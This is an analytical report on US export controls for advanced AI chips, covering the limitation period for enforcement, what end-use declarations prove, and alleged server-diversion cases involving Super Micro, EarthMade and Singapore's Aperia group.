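A civil settlement can cover conduct from several years earlier. Teledyne FLIR, which makes thermal cameras, agreed on 26 February 2026 to pay $1 million over 19 alleged violations that it had disclosed itself, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Fines Teledyne FLIR $1 Million For Unlicensed China-Related Thermal Camera Exports* (2026). Nine were exports to China from a Swedish affiliate, which had partly miscalculated how much controlled US content the cameras contained. Eight more were sales to a company at an address that BIS had put on the Entity List because shell companies used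 it. BIS also alleged that in a 2018 project with a Chinese drone maker, FLIR had set prices to keep the US content below the legal threshold.

That project was more than seven years old when BIS settled. A company can give up the limitation defence, and FLIR presumably did so by signing a tolling agreement or through a waiver in the settlement. BIS's settlement agreements commonly include such a waiver. Cadence must have done something similar for its older sales, and the criminal case against it also included a conspiracy that continued into 2021.

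The limit therefore seems to constrain the government only slightly in cases against large companies. These companies want to keep their American suppliers and customers, so they cooperate, which usually includes giving BIS more time. The limit could matter much more in a case against a broker who refuses to cooperate, because the government has to finish within the statutory period or ask a judge for more time.

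The criminal chip cases look quick by comparison, but the table includes only cases the government brought, so it can't show how often the limit defeats a case. The AI chip controls were also barely four years old in late 2026, so no prosecution under them could have taken five years. Any slow cases from 2022 and 2023 are still open or undiscovered.

### The bills for a ten-year limit

*H.R. 8202* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would give ECRA its own limit of ten years for civil and criminal cases. Ryan Mackenzie, a Pennsylvania Republican, introduced it on 6 April 2026 with Joaquin Castro, a Texas Democrat. They argue in *Mackenzie, Castro Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Strengthen Export Control Enforcement* (Office of Congressman Ryan Mackenzie, 2026) that violators increasingly use shell companies, complex networks and long-running schemes that investigators need more time to uncover.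 The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill by 44 votes to 0 on 22 April.

On 7 August, Senators Jon Husted and Mark Warner introduced a companion bill with identical operative wording, S. 5380, *To provide for a ten-year statute of limitations for export control violations* (U.S. Senate, 2026). LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2026) lists no action after the bill's referral to the Banking Committee.

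Under both bills, issuing a charging letter would count as starting a civil case. The deadline in the 2024 sanctions provision is slightly easier for the government to meet, because Treasury can meet it by issuing a pre-penalty notice, which is an earlier step. BIS's nearest equivalent is the proposed charging letter, which the bills do not mention.

Despite the bills' broader titles, their criminal half covers only offences under ECRA's own criminal clause. Smuggling, general conspiracy and false statements would keep the five-year limit. In a case like Gatekeeper, prosecutors would have ten years to bring the ECRA conspiracy charge that Benlin Yuan faces but only five to bring the smuggling conspiracy charge against Fanyue Gong.

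The bills might shorten the period for some foreign companies, because they contain no exception for offenders outside the United States. On the *Straub* reading, there is now no deadline for bringing a civil case against a reseller abroad, and the bills would set one of ten years.

Neither bill addresses violations already committed, and neither did the 2024 provision. Braverman and Wong thought applying the 2024 provision to earlier conduct could invite a constitutional challenge, particularly in criminal cases. The Constitution forbids *ex post facto* laws, which punish people retrospectively, and in *Stogner v. California* (2003) the Supreme Court held that a legislature cannot revive a prosecution after its deadline has passed. Vinson & Elkins therefore expected, in *Not So Fast*, that expired sanctions claims would remain barred. Lower courts have generally let legislatures extend a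 criminal deadline that is still running, and Sidley expected the same result in civil cases.

Treasury took that view. It applies the ten-year limit to sanctions violations committed after 24 April 2019, five years before the change, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *New law doubles liability term for sanctions violations*. If BIS did the same and Congress acted before 21 October 2027, the longer limit would cover every violation of the 2022 chip controls.

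Mackenzie also tried to attach his text to the annual defence bill, submitting it in June as *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). The House Republican Cloakroom's *H.R. 8800* lists amendments for the House floor, largely in alphabetical order of sponsor, and his name is missing from where it would fall. The House therefore probably never voted on his amendment before passing its version of the bill on 22 July.

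Negotiators could still have added the provision to the final text of 8 December. AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026), relaying a Bloomberg report, names three other export control bills in the House text and describes Congress as on track to pass them within days. It does not mention a ten-year limit. This is weak evidence that the provision was left out, since a one-page amendment to a bill of that size can easily go unreported. On 9 December 2026 the limit was still five years.

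### Objections to a longer period

The EAR require companies to keep export records for five years, and neither bill would change that. A distributor that sold servers in January 2027 could lawfully destroy its files five years later and still face charges in 2036. By then it would no longer have the buyer's declaration or the screening results that might show it had acted carefully. BIS could fix this by lengthening the period, as Treasury did in March 2025 when it raised its own from five years to ten. But companies that never broke the law would bear most of the cost. Sidley expects the longer sanctions limit to make mergers more expensive too, because buyers will want to examine a decade of a target's transactions.

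Old civil cases are likely to favour the government, even though it bears the burden of proof and evidence becomes less reliable for both sides over time. The government may find it harder to show what a sales manager knew eight years earlier, but BIS does not have to prove knowledge for most civil violations. An invoice and a shipping record may be enough, and they do not deteriorate as a witness's memory does. A company seeking a lower fine because it acted in good faith may depend much more on staff who have since left.

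A deadline also forces officials to choose which cases to pursue. With ten years available, investigators may leave difficult files until year eight, when the chips will be obsolete and any harm from their use already done. Late fines can still deter other sellers, but they can't retrieve a server or stop the next shipment. BIS already has faster tools for that, including seizures and temporary denial orders, which the length of the limitation period has little effect on.

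Opponents could add that prosecutors don't seem to need the time, since they charged Hsu, Geng and Yang within months of their last alleged acts. But those cases involved suspects, phones and warehouses inside the United States. A sale from a Malaysian reseller to a buyer in Shenzhen, with the contract in one country and the bank records in another, would probably take much longer to prove.

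## What an end-use declaration can and cannot show

Prosecutors would probably start a case against a foreign reseller with the buyer's end-use declaration. A seller can get one at almost no cost, but an honest buyer and a smuggler may give identical answers. US law also requires a declaration in only a few sales of AI chips.

### Which documents the law requires

The EAR provide for two official forms that accompany licence applications. The PRC End-User Statement covers exports to mainland China (the People's Republic of China, or PRC). BIS's *§ 748.10 People's Republic of China (PRC) End-User Statement* requires applicants to have one for controlled computers of any value and for other controlled goods worth more than $50,000 in total. Even a single H200 server needs a statement if it is going to Shanghai, though not if it is going to Hong Kong. China's Ministry of Commerce issues the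 statement, and a ministry official signs and seals it. BIS therefore relies partly on assurances from the Chinese government, whose armed forces are a main reason for the controls.

For other countries, the equivalent is the Statement by Ultimate Consignee and Purchaser, which the companies receiving and buying the goods must both sign. According to the eCFR's *§ 748.11 Statement by Ultimate Consignee and Purchaser*, BIS requires it only when a licence application includes certain major defence equipment, though officials can ask for it in other cases. The signer cannot be an outside agent, and must know the facts personally and have the power to control how the company uses the goods.

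BIS also prescribes the content. The signer describes the intended use, promises not to resell the goods in breach of the statement or the EAR, and acknowledges that a false answer can lead to prison, a fine or loss of access to US exports. BIS does not accept preprinted details on company letterhead as evidence of the signer's identity or the goods' destination.

An exporter needs neither form for a sale that requires no licence. Smugglers try to make their purchases look like such sales, as Hsu did in Operation Gatekeeper by buying from Lenovo inside the United States.

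Sellers fill the gap with their own certificates. BIS's *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) recommends asking customers where they will install the goods, where their ultimate parent has its headquarters, and whether they will use the goods, resell them or rent out their computing power. The customer also promises to comply with the EAR and to pass the same duty on to its customers. BIS presents these as suggestions, and sellers can keep using their existing forms.

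| Document | Who signs | Does the law require it? |
|---|---|---|
| PRC End-User Statement | The importer and China's Ministry of Commerce | Yes, for most licence applications for chips or servers going to the mainland |
| Statement by Ultimate Consignee and Purchaser | The companies receiving and buying the goods | Only for some defence equipment, or if BIS asks |
| Private end-use certificate | The customer | Generally no, but BIS recommends it |
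| Data-centre attestation | The data-centre operator | Generally no, but BIS recommends it |

A licence turns some of these statements into legal limits. Under BIS's *§ 750.7 Issuance of licenses*, a licence covers only the items, uses and parties described in the application, and a condition can narrow it further. If the exporter names a university as the end user but the servers go to a cloud company, the licence does not cover the shipment. According to BIS's *standard license condition faqs*, standard wording on every licence makes the exporter responsible for telling the buyer and end user about the conditions that apply to them. Morrison Foerster explains that licence conditions under the January 2026 policy on H200-class chips also restrict remote access by customers from countries such as Iran, North Korea and Russia.

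### What a signature changes in law

A declaration is evidence of what the seller believed. BIS's "know your customer" guidance, *Supplement No. 3 to Part 732*, generally allows a seller to rely on what a customer says and repeat it in export filings, with no duty to "go behind" those statements unless a red flag appears. The declaration therefore supports a claim that the seller did not know of a diversion, even under the EAR's broad definition of knowledge. It can help defeat a criminal charge or persuade officials that a civil case is not egregious.

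An end-use declaration does not protect the seller from every civil penalty, because BIS usually doesn't have to prove that the seller knew where the goods were going. BIS's guidance states, "This guidance does not change or interpret the EAR." BIS (2004) proposed deleting that line and creating a formal safe harbour for exporters who followed set steps. The line is still there, so following the guidance gives a seller a good argument but does not make them immune.

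A false declaration can itself be a violation by the buyer. ECRA and BIS regulations both forbid false certifications made to the government "indirectly through any other person". A reseller in Kuala Lumpur who lies to a supplier in California may therefore break US law when the supplier copies the lie into its export filing. The filing matters because these provisions cover statements made in investigations and export documents, not every lie in a private sale.

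Bringing that charge against a foreign shell company is much harder. Prosecutors must establish who signed and prove that he knew the statement was false, and they may be unable to extradite him. The signer may be a hired director who knows nothing about the business, or may not exist. In the server-smuggling cases, prosecutors allege that some declarations were forged.

### What the seller has to ask

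Under the guidance, sellers should look for abnormal facts, or "red flags", and investigate any they find. The examples, which have accumulated since 1996, include a small bakery that orders several sophisticated lasers and a customer who declines routine installation. If the inquiry explains the red flag, the sale can go ahead. Otherwise, the seller should refuse the order, or submit the facts to BIS, for example in a licence application, and wait. A seller who ships anyway risks being found to have had "knowledge" of a violation.

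BIS also warns companies not to "self-blind". Telling sales staff not to discuss the destination with customers does not protect a company, and officials would usually treat the instruction as an aggravating factor. What one employee knows can count as the company's knowledge, so sales staff need a way to report their doubts to someone who can stop a shipment.

Finding a red flag is of little use if the company acts on it too narrowly. Lawyers at Cadence spotted signs linking its Chinese customer to a military university and worked to drop the customer. But Miller & Chevalier report that Cadence kept exporting to an associated company, which led to a further charge of proceeding with knowledge of a violation.

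In May 2025 BIS added 11 red flags for advanced chips. They include a customer that had never received such chips before October 2022, an unknown installation address, an office shared with a party on a US restricted list, and a data centre that can't confirm it has enough power, cooling and space. Another is a cloud company that can't affirm that its users aren't headquartered in China. BIS separately advises sellers to check when a new customer was incorporated, and to look more closely at data centres able to run 10 megawatts or more of advanced servers.

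Several of these signs appear in the criminal complaint against ALX Solutions, the California company in the Geng and Yang case. According to Morrison Foerster, the company was formed 20 days after the relevant licence requirement began. It allegedly named freight forwarders as the final recipients of goods and took payments from companies that received none of them.

Suppose a cloud company in Malaysia orders 100 Blackwell servers from an American manufacturer at $300,000 each. The cloud company signs a certificate stating that it has no Chinese parent and will run every server itself at a data centre near Kuala Lumpur. The manufacturer then makes inquiries.

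| What the manufacturer learns | Why it matters | What might explain it |
|---|---|---|
| The customer was incorporated in 2025 | It has no record of buying such chips before the controls | Audited accounts and contracts with its own customers |
| Its registered address is a virtual office | Nobody may work there | A lease for real premises |
| The delivery address belongs to a freight forwarder | A forwarder has no use for 100 servers | A booking for onward delivery to the data centre |
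| The customer declines installation, which the price includes | It may not intend to install the servers | A qualified engineering team that the seller can interview |
| The data centre has 400 kilowatts of spare power | The servers need far more | A power contract at a second site |

The site's limited power supply is the most serious warning sign. If each server draws about 14 kilowatts, the order needs 1,400 kilowatts before cooling, and the site can run only 28 of the 100 servers. The customer's age is a much weaker warning sign, since many honest cloud companies are also new.

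If the customer replies that it plans to open a second site next year, the manufacturer still doesn't know where 72 of the servers will go, and a second signed certificate would not establish that. Cutting the order to 28 servers would solve the power problem but leave the virtual office and the forwarder unexplained. If the manufacturer ships all 100 and they turn up in Shenzhen, its files will contain both the declaration and the data centre power figure that contradicted it.

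### How much a signed form proves

Suppose that 5 per cent of buyers intend to divert their servers. Every honest buyer signs the declaration, and so do 98 per cent of the diverters. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence,

chance that a signer is a diverter = (0.05 × 0.98) / (0.05 × 0.98 + 0.95 × 1) = 4.9%

If 50 out of 1,000 buyers are diverters, and 49 of them sign the declaration along with all 950 honest buyers, then 49 of the 999 signers are diverters. A signature therefore lowers the seller's estimate of the chance that a buyer is a diverter from 5 per cent to about 4.9 per cent.

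An inspection provides much stronger evidence. If inspectors visit all the signers, expose half of the diverters and clear every honest buyer, the chance that a buyer who passes is a diverter falls to 2.5 per cent. Proof of enough electrical power could be about as informative. In the final row below, 40 per cent of the diverters who sign can produce this proof, compared with 95 per cent of honest buyers. All these rates are invented.

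| What the buyer has passed | Diverters who pass | Honest buyers who pass | Chance that a buyer who passes is a diverter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 50 of 50 | 950 of 950 | 5.0% |
| Signed form | 49 of 50 | 950 of 950 | 4.9% |
| Signed form and inspection | About 25 of 50 | 950 of 950 | 2.5% |
| Signed form and proof of power | About 20 of 50 | About 903 of 950 | 2.1% |

On these figures, a buyer who signs but can't show enough power has a 38 per cent chance of being a diverter, which would justify stopping the sale until the buyer explains. But about 47 honest buyers also fail the power test and have to answer more questions.

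Collecting more signatures hardly helps. If a distributor, a reseller and three other parties all sign, and each signature is independent evidence of the same quality, the chance falls only to 4.5 per cent. The parties often copy one another's answers, so the extra forms add even less evidence than this.

A refusal to sign looks like strong evidence of diversion in this example, because only diverters refuse. BIS accordingly treats unwillingness to answer as a possible red flag. But if 2 per cent of honest buyers also refuse, perhaps because their lawyers object to the wording, neither a refusal nor a signature helps the seller distinguish them from diverters.

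The share of chips at risk can also be larger than the share of buyers who divert them. If 5 per cent of buyers are diverters, and each orders five times as many servers as an honest buyer, diverters order about 21 per cent of the servers. This is a reason to check large orders first.

Smugglers can also read BIS's published list, and a website and a real office cost little, so those signs will probably become less useful as they adapt. A contract for more than a megawatt of power costs much more to obtain for show, although a smuggler could use the name of a real data centre that has the capacity.

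### When a true statement becomes false

A buyer may sign the declaration honestly and change its plans later. It might sell the servers when a newer model comes out, or a Chinese company might buy the business. If the buyer goes bankrupt, a liquidator who never signed it may auction the machines.

Suppose that 2 per cent of the honest buyers in the example divert their servers each year. After four years, about 74 of the 950 will have done so, more than the 49 who lied at the start. No check at the time of sale could have caught them, because their declarations were true when they made them.

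The law partly covers changes that occur after a declaration is signed. In the text published by Casemine, ECRA's ban on false statements treats a certification as "continuing in effect", so a signer who stays silent after the facts change may commit a violation. Anyone who signs the official consignee statement must promptly send a replacement if the facts or intentions in it change. A private certificate contains a similar promise only if the seller includes one. A later sale to a Chinese company can be an unlawful reexport or in-country transfer regardless of what the signer declared on the original form.

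These duties still depend on the buyer to report itself, and the seller often cannot see what happens to the servers after delivery. A seller who hears of a problem can refuse further orders, as Nvidia did in June 2025 with Megaspeed, a Singapore company that US prosecutors are still investigating, according to the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026). Refusing orders does not affect the servers the customer already has.

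### TSMC, Sophgo and Huawei

The largest known failure to establish an end user involved TSMC, which makes chips to other companies' designs. In autumn 2024 the Canadian research firm TechInsights took apart Huawei's Ascend 910B, one of China's leading AI processors, and found silicon made by TSMC. Huawei is on the Entity List, and TSMC says it has not supplied the company since September 2020. The silicon matched a design that TSMC was making for Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, according to Claims Journal's *TSMC Could Face $1B or More Fine From US Probe, Sources Say* (2025), a Reuters report.

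Lennart Heim, a researcher at RAND, estimated that TSMC had made nearly three million chips to this design and that they had probably ended up with Huawei. Sophgo denied any business relationship with Huawei. A declaration from Sophgo would presumably have contained the same denial, so TSMC needed some other way to find out who the chips were for.

Heim argued that the design alone should have been enough for TSMC to refuse to make it for any company headquartered in China, because it was for AI and there was a risk of diversion. In its annual report for 2025, TSMC replies in general terms that foundries may be unable to verify a chip's controlled features independently and have a limited view of who uses the final product. Its report for 2024 made only the second point.

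TSMC's argument is stronger about the customer than about the chip. BIS's guidance describes how a foundry can estimate a design's transistor count, by multiplying the transistor density of its manufacturing process by the chip's area or by running standard software on the design file. Either method would help show that a chip had enough transistors to warrant questions, but would not reveal that the designer was passing its chips to Huawei.

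TSMC stopped shipping to Sophgo and notified the US and Taiwanese authorities in October 2024. The following month, the Commerce Department ordered TSMC to halt shipments to China of AI chips made with its more advanced processes. In January 2025 the department added Sophgo to the Entity List, which already included Huawei. Reuters' sources said TSMC could face a penalty of $1 billion or more, based on the maximum of twice the transaction value. That implies at least $500 million in sales, or about $170 a chip if the sales included all three million chips.

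BIS had taken no public action against TSMC when Reuters reported this in April 2025. In its annual report for 2025, published in 2026, TSMC mentions no penalty and says it is still cooperating with requests for information. TSMC stopped the shipments in late 2024, so the five-year limit on the last of them would expire in late 2029, or later if the company has signed a tolling agreement.

BIS now relies less on what chip designers say. Under the November 2026 rule, foundries can no longer assume a chip's performance from the customer's specifications, and TSMC has reportedly paused some shipments to Chinese designers (Morales 2026, *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers*).

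### Why sellers should still ask

A declaration that barely changes the odds of diversion can still be useful after a diversion. It records a named person's specific account of who would receive the goods. Without one, a reseller could claim that nobody had told him about the restrictions, or that the supplier had known all along that the goods were going to China. BIS advises sellers to tell customers about the licence requirement before doing business with them. If the declaration repeats that warning, the signature helps prosecutors show that the reseller knew a sale to China was unlawful.

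Investigators can also check the answers by visiting an address, searching for a parent company in a register, or asking a data centre whether it has heard of the customer. BIS suggests that sellers look for simpler inconsistencies too, such as a phone number from the wrong country. Even if a smuggler would sign any declaration, a long form with specific questions is therefore better than a one-line promise not to export to China.

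Declarations may change the behaviour of honest companies most. A manager who has to state where the company's ultimate parent has its headquarters must find out, and may discover that the sale needs a licence. A distributor who has promised to pass on the EAR's requirements has a reason to question its own customers, because it could lose its supply of American chips if the promise is false. These benefits justify a few hours of paperwork on a $30 million order.

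A seller may wrongly treat the form as the end of its inquiry. A salesperson paid on commission has a financial incentive to accept a completed certificate, and a compliance officer with hundreds of orders may only check that someone has signed it. In the invented Malaysian order, the signed certificate would have passed that check, and the seller would have learned only by calling the data centre that there was nowhere to run most of the servers.

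## How servers reach China through third countries

In the largest AI chip case so far, prosecutors allege that insiders at Super Micro, a California company that builds AI servers, helped a customer deceive the company's own compliance team. On 19 March 2026, they unsealed an indictment in Manhattan accusing three men connected with the company of conspiring to send its servers to China through Taiwan and Southeast Asia. A superseding indictment on 8 December replaced the original and added a defendant. One man has pleaded guilty, but no jury has yet ruled on the allegations.

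### The Super Micro case

Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw co-founded Super Micro and sat on its board, Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang was a manager in its Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun was an outside broker. According to the Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, Liaw and Chang worked with brokers who had customers in China. They allegedly directed executives of a Southeast Asian company, identified in the indictment only as Company-1, to order servers in its own name.

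Super Micro assembled many of the servers in the United States, shipped them to its facilities in Taiwan and delivered them to Company-1 in Southeast Asia. Company-1 then allegedly had a logistics firm repackage the servers in unmarked boxes and send them to China, which nobody had a licence to do. Until that last leg, the shipments looked like those of a manufacturer supplying a regional customer through its own site in Taiwan.

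Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion of servers between 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors allege that at least $510 million of American-assembled servers went to China between late April and mid-May 2025. That is roughly $170 million a week, more than the $160 million the Gatekeeper ring exported or tried to export in eight months.

To get the orders approved, the defendants and Company-1's executives allegedly prepared false records showing that Company-1 would use the servers itself. They also faked leases to suggest that it had enough data-centre space, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China*, which summarises the indictment. The servers contained Nvidia's H100, H200 and B200 chips. If they cost $300,000 to $500,000 each, $2.5 billion would buy between 5,000 and 8,300 of them. At 10 to 14 kilowatts a server, Company-1 would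 have needed roughly 70 to 85 megawatts of power, excluding cooling. A seller would have been right to ask for proof of capacity, but a forged lease could have passed as proof unless the seller checked with the landlord or the power company.

The defendants also allegedly staged thousands of non-working replicas of Super Micro's servers. For an audit by Super Micro in August 2025, they allegedly set out replicas in a warehouse Company-1 had rented, in place of servers that had already left for China. Some of the same replicas were later prepared for a Commerce Department inspection in December 2025. Surveillance cameras allegedly recorded Sun and another broker unpacking them, using a hair dryer to remove and attach labels and serial number stickers, and repacking them in Super Micro's boxes.

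### Megaspeed and the new defendant

The superseding indictment adds Shuwei "Sam" Shao, who owns a Chinese electronics company. It also connects the case to Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that the Commerce Department has been investigating since 2024. The Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026) describes diversion "on Behalf of Megaspeed and its Customers". Shao allegedly financed the purchases, coordinated shipment to China and used his own companies to hide who the orders were for. One of those companies develops components for Chinese missile and radar systems, according to The Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026).

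Super Micro stopped dealing with Megaspeed in February 2025. Company-1 was still receiving servers that spring and underwent an audit in August, so it is probably not Megaspeed. Liaw allegedly looked for another way to supply Megaspeed. Inquisitr's *US charges Chinese executive Shuwei Shao with conspiring to send Nvidia servers* (2026), an article produced with AI tools from court documents and news reports, reports that Sun told Liaw that Megaspeed could not pass Super Micro's compliance checks. Liaw then allegedly asked Sun to order more than 1,000 servers through a Japanese company, and wrote in a text message that Megaspeed was the real buyer. If prosecutors can prove this, it shows that banning one customer achieves little when someone inside the seller is willing to find a substitute buyer.

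In July 2025, Liaw allegedly urged Shao by text to "quickly order 256 servers". He also pressed compliance staff who had raised concerns to "speed up" their review, according to Gulf News' *Nvidia chip diversion* (2026). The messages are useful evidence of intent because they date from the time of the sales. Liaw's lawyers have yet to respond to them at trial.

Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and Chang and Shao are fugitives. Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026 under an agreement with prosecutors, according to Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China*. That article appeared on 10 October, so EconoTimes's November date for the plea is wrong. The plea is strong evidence that a conspiracy existed, but it does not establish Liaw's part in it or how many servers reached China.

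Prosecutors have not charged Super Micro, which blames "three rogue individuals" for subverting its controls, according to The Straits Times' *US alleges Chinese CEO worked with S’pore-based Megaspeed to divert Nvidia technology* (2026). The company could still face a civil penalty, because BIS does not have to prove intent for an unlicensed export. The maximum penalty on $510 million of servers would be about $1.02 billion. Super Micro could argue for a much smaller penalty by showing that its staff deceived it, though Liaw's seniority would make that harder.

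Megaspeed also faces no charges. Prosecutors say it presents itself as an ordinary cloud provider while helping to divert Nvidia technology to China, Gulf News reports. On 9 December the company replied that it had never employed Shao or authorised him to act for it, according to ABC News' *Megaspeed distances itself from Chinese CEO accused in scheme to divert Nvidia* (2026). A jury may therefore have to decide whether Shao was buying for Megaspeed or only using its name.

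### Greg Lui and EarthMade

Greg Lui owned EarthMade Computer, a technology supplier near Los Angeles. Prosecutors allege that he and others used it to buy more than $300 million of controlled servers in 2023 and 2024 and send them to China through Malaysia and Singapore. They allegedly submitted false documents naming permitted users and destinations (Kovar, 2026, *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme*).

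Such documents cannot easily hide where a company's money comes from. Between January and October 2024, EarthMade received more than $176 million from two shipping companies in Malaysia. Shipping companies have little use for AI servers, so payments of that size suggest the two companies were buying for someone else. EarthMade's suppliers would not have seen the transfers, but its bank could have.

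In one transaction, Lui ordered 27 servers for about $7.6 million, or $281,000 each. If that price was typical and each server held eight chips, $300 million would have bought about 1,070 servers, with about 8,500 chips in total. An FBI official quoted by the Department of Justice said Lui had allegedly sold to the Chinese government. Prosecutors still have to prove the charges.

The case took longer to bring than the other American chip prosecutions. The grand jury returned the indictment on 29 September 2026, according to Prokerala's *US man charged in $300 million China tech case* (2026). That was at least 21 months after the last alleged shipment and up to three years and nine months after the first. The indictment was within the five-year limit, but if a similar investigation had begun two years later, prosecutors could have been too late to charge the oldest violations.

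### Singapore's fraud case

Singapore is prosecuting related conduct as ordinary fraud. An anonymous tip led its authorities to servers that companies in Singapore had bought and sent on to Malaysia. Police charged three men in February 2025, and by November 2026 five people and six companies faced charges.

The main defendants ran the Aperia Group, a set of Singapore technology companies. Chua (2026), in *Nvidia chips case*, reports that the group's chief executive, finance chief and head of sales allegedly conspired to tell Dell, Super Micro and Asus that an Aperia company would be the end user of servers. The alleged lies ran from November 2023 to February 2025. A fourth defendant, Li Ming, allegedly told Super Micro that a company called Luxuriate Your Life would keep its servers and lease them out. Police have blocked the sale of a bungalow worth about 55 million Singapore dollars and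 seized about 1 million Singapore dollars from bank accounts.

The four had not entered pleas when police announced further charges on 1 July 2026, according to *Singapore police say AI chip fraud suspects face additional fraud and money* (2026). AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips fraud* (2026) reports that in November police charged a fifth person, Shi Bingzhe, over 917 servers that two other companies bought from Aperia in 41 transactions. Police say he had reasonable grounds to believe the servers were the proceeds of fraud. At $300,000 each, the servers would be worth $275 million.

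Treating the false declaration as fraud gives prosecutors less to prove. An American charge of unlicensed reexport requires evidence of where the goods went. The crime alleged in Singapore was complete once the buyer deceived the supplier, so prosecutors there do not need to trace a server to Shenzhen or persuade a court to apply American export rules. A conviction would therefore not prove that any of the servers reached China. Singapore's authorities have publicly traced them only as far as Malaysia.

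The three cases have a similar structure, although prosecutors in two countries chose different offences.

| | Super Micro | Lui | Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declared user | Company-1, in Southeast Asia | Permissible users named in false documents | Aperia companies or Luxuriate Your Life |
| Transit country | Taiwan, then an unnamed Southeast Asian country | Malaysia and Singapore | Singapore, then Malaysia |
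| Alleged false document | End-user records and data-centre leases | Papers naming users and destinations | End-user statements to suppliers |
| How authorities discovered it | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Anonymous tip |
| Time from first alleged conduct to first charge | Up to 2.2 years | Up to 3.7 years | 1.3 years |
| Time from last alleged conduct to first charge | About 3 months | At least 1.7 years | Less than a month |

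The authorities have not said in any of the three cases that the declaration itself exposed the scheme. The Singapore investigation and the Gatekeeper raid in New Jersey each began when someone reported what they knew. These are only two cases, but they support the House committee's proposal to reward whistleblowers.

### What a third country contributes

Shipping through a third country lets a smuggler present a believable customer. Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand have real data-centre industries, so an order for several hundred servers there need not look strange. The same order from a trading company in Hong Kong would require a licence application, but one from a buyer in Kuala Lumpur who declares no Chinese parent and no plan to resell generally would not, so BIS may not see the order before it ships.

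Shipping servers through third countries also divides the evidence among governments. In the Super Micro case, American export records would show a shipment to Taiwan, and Taiwanese records a shipment to Southeast Asia. Only records in the last country could show boxes leaving for China, and the boxes were allegedly unmarked. An investigator needs all three sets of records to trace one server. American agents can subpoena the American records but usually have to request the others from foreign governments. Singapore also had to seek information about Super Micro from abroad for its own inquiries.

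Local law in the third country may not forbid the final shipment to China. US regulations impose the licence requirement for reexports, but customs officers in another country enforce that country's own list of controlled goods. If AI servers are not on that list, a company can declare them accurately and send them to China without breaking local export law. AsiaOne reports that a Singapore minister, Tan See Leng, promised in 2025 to act against companies that use deception to evade export controls, "in accordance with Singapore laws". This is narrower than a promise to enforce every US licence requirement.

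Malaysia and Taiwan have begun to tighten their own export controls. Malaysia's trade ministry announced in July 2025 that companies need a permit to export, transship or carry American high-performance AI chips through the country. Tom's Hardware's *Taiwan targets illicit AI server exports to China with five-year prison terms* reported in October 2026 that Taiwan is adding AI servers and the latest chips to its controlled exports. Once the change takes effect, smugglers will risk up to five years in prison, a fine of about $92,500, or both. Taiwan's economy minister linked the policy to commitments in a trade deal with the United States.

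| Government | What it can punish | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Unlicensed export or reexport to China | Suspects and records abroad |
| Singapore | Deceiving a supplier about the end user | Proving who knew the statement was false |
| Malaysia | Moving the chips without a permit, since July 2025 | Finding shipments under false descriptions |
| Taiwan | Exporting controlled servers unlawfully, once its new rules take effect | A false but plausible buyer in another country |

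Taiwan's fine is less than a third of the price of one server, so only the prison term is likely to deter anyone. The new rules would not necessarily have stopped the alleged Super Micro scheme, because the servers left Taiwan for a declared user in Southeast Asia, and a Taiwanese official reading the papers would have seen the same false name that Super Micro's compliance staff saw. But the rules would let Taiwanese prosecutors bring their own charge against someone like Chang, whom the United States cannot extradite.

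Malaysia's permit requirement could help American prosecutors extradite suspects, who will find it harder to argue that they broke only American law now that Malaysia controls these shipments itself. Smugglers can respond by moving to a country without such a rule, but a large server order would still have to look normal there.

### Chinese-owned buyers and rented computers

Chinese companies can also obtain or use Nvidia's best chips without smuggling. In November 2026, CBS News' *2 California companies are buying Nvidia's most advanced chips* (2026) identified two Chinese-owned buyers in the United States. One is RiCloud AI, a data-centre company in San Jose. Nvidia lists it as a preferred partner, which gives it priority access to chips and support. Faisal (2026), in *CBS Investigation*, reports that Nvidia counts its sales to RiCloud as American sales. The other company changed its name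 after the United States blacklisted its parent, according to *based firms with Chinese owners buying advanced Nvidia's most advanced chips* (2026).

A Chinese-owned company can generally buy servers in San Jose and run them in California, because the purchase is not an export. The licence rule for companies with a Chinese parent applies when chips leave the United States or are moved once abroad. The seller would break the law if it went ahead with the sale knowing that the buyer was about to ship the servers to China without a licence, but Chinese ownership alone does not prove that the buyer plans to do so.

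Some of these companies later leased or sold chips to firms in Southeast Asia, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026), and these transfers are harder to classify. A sale to an Indonesian company with no Chinese owner or user may be lawful. If the Chinese-owned seller instead sends the servers to its own data centre in Indonesia, it probably needs a licence because its parent is Chinese. A lease falls between the two, since the Chinese-owned company still owns the machines while another company runs them.

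| What happens | Likely position at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|
| A Chinese-owned company buys servers in California and keeps them there | Generally lawful without a licence |
| It sells them to a Southeast Asian company with no Chinese parent or user | Generally lawful without a licence |
| It installs them in its own data centre in Southeast Asia | Needs a licence |
| It leases them to a Southeast Asian company | Depends on who controls and uses them |
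| A data centre abroad rents large amounts of computing power to a Chinese company | Needs a licence under the November 2026 rule |
| Anyone sends the servers on to China without a licence | Unlawful |

Renting servers abroad can give a Chinese AI developer much of what it wants from a chip. Its engineers can train a model from Beijing on servers in Malaysia without any hardware entering China. This was often legal before the November 2026 rule. Renting is less secure for the developer than owning, because the operator or its government can cut off access. It also leaves the servers where inspectors can find them.

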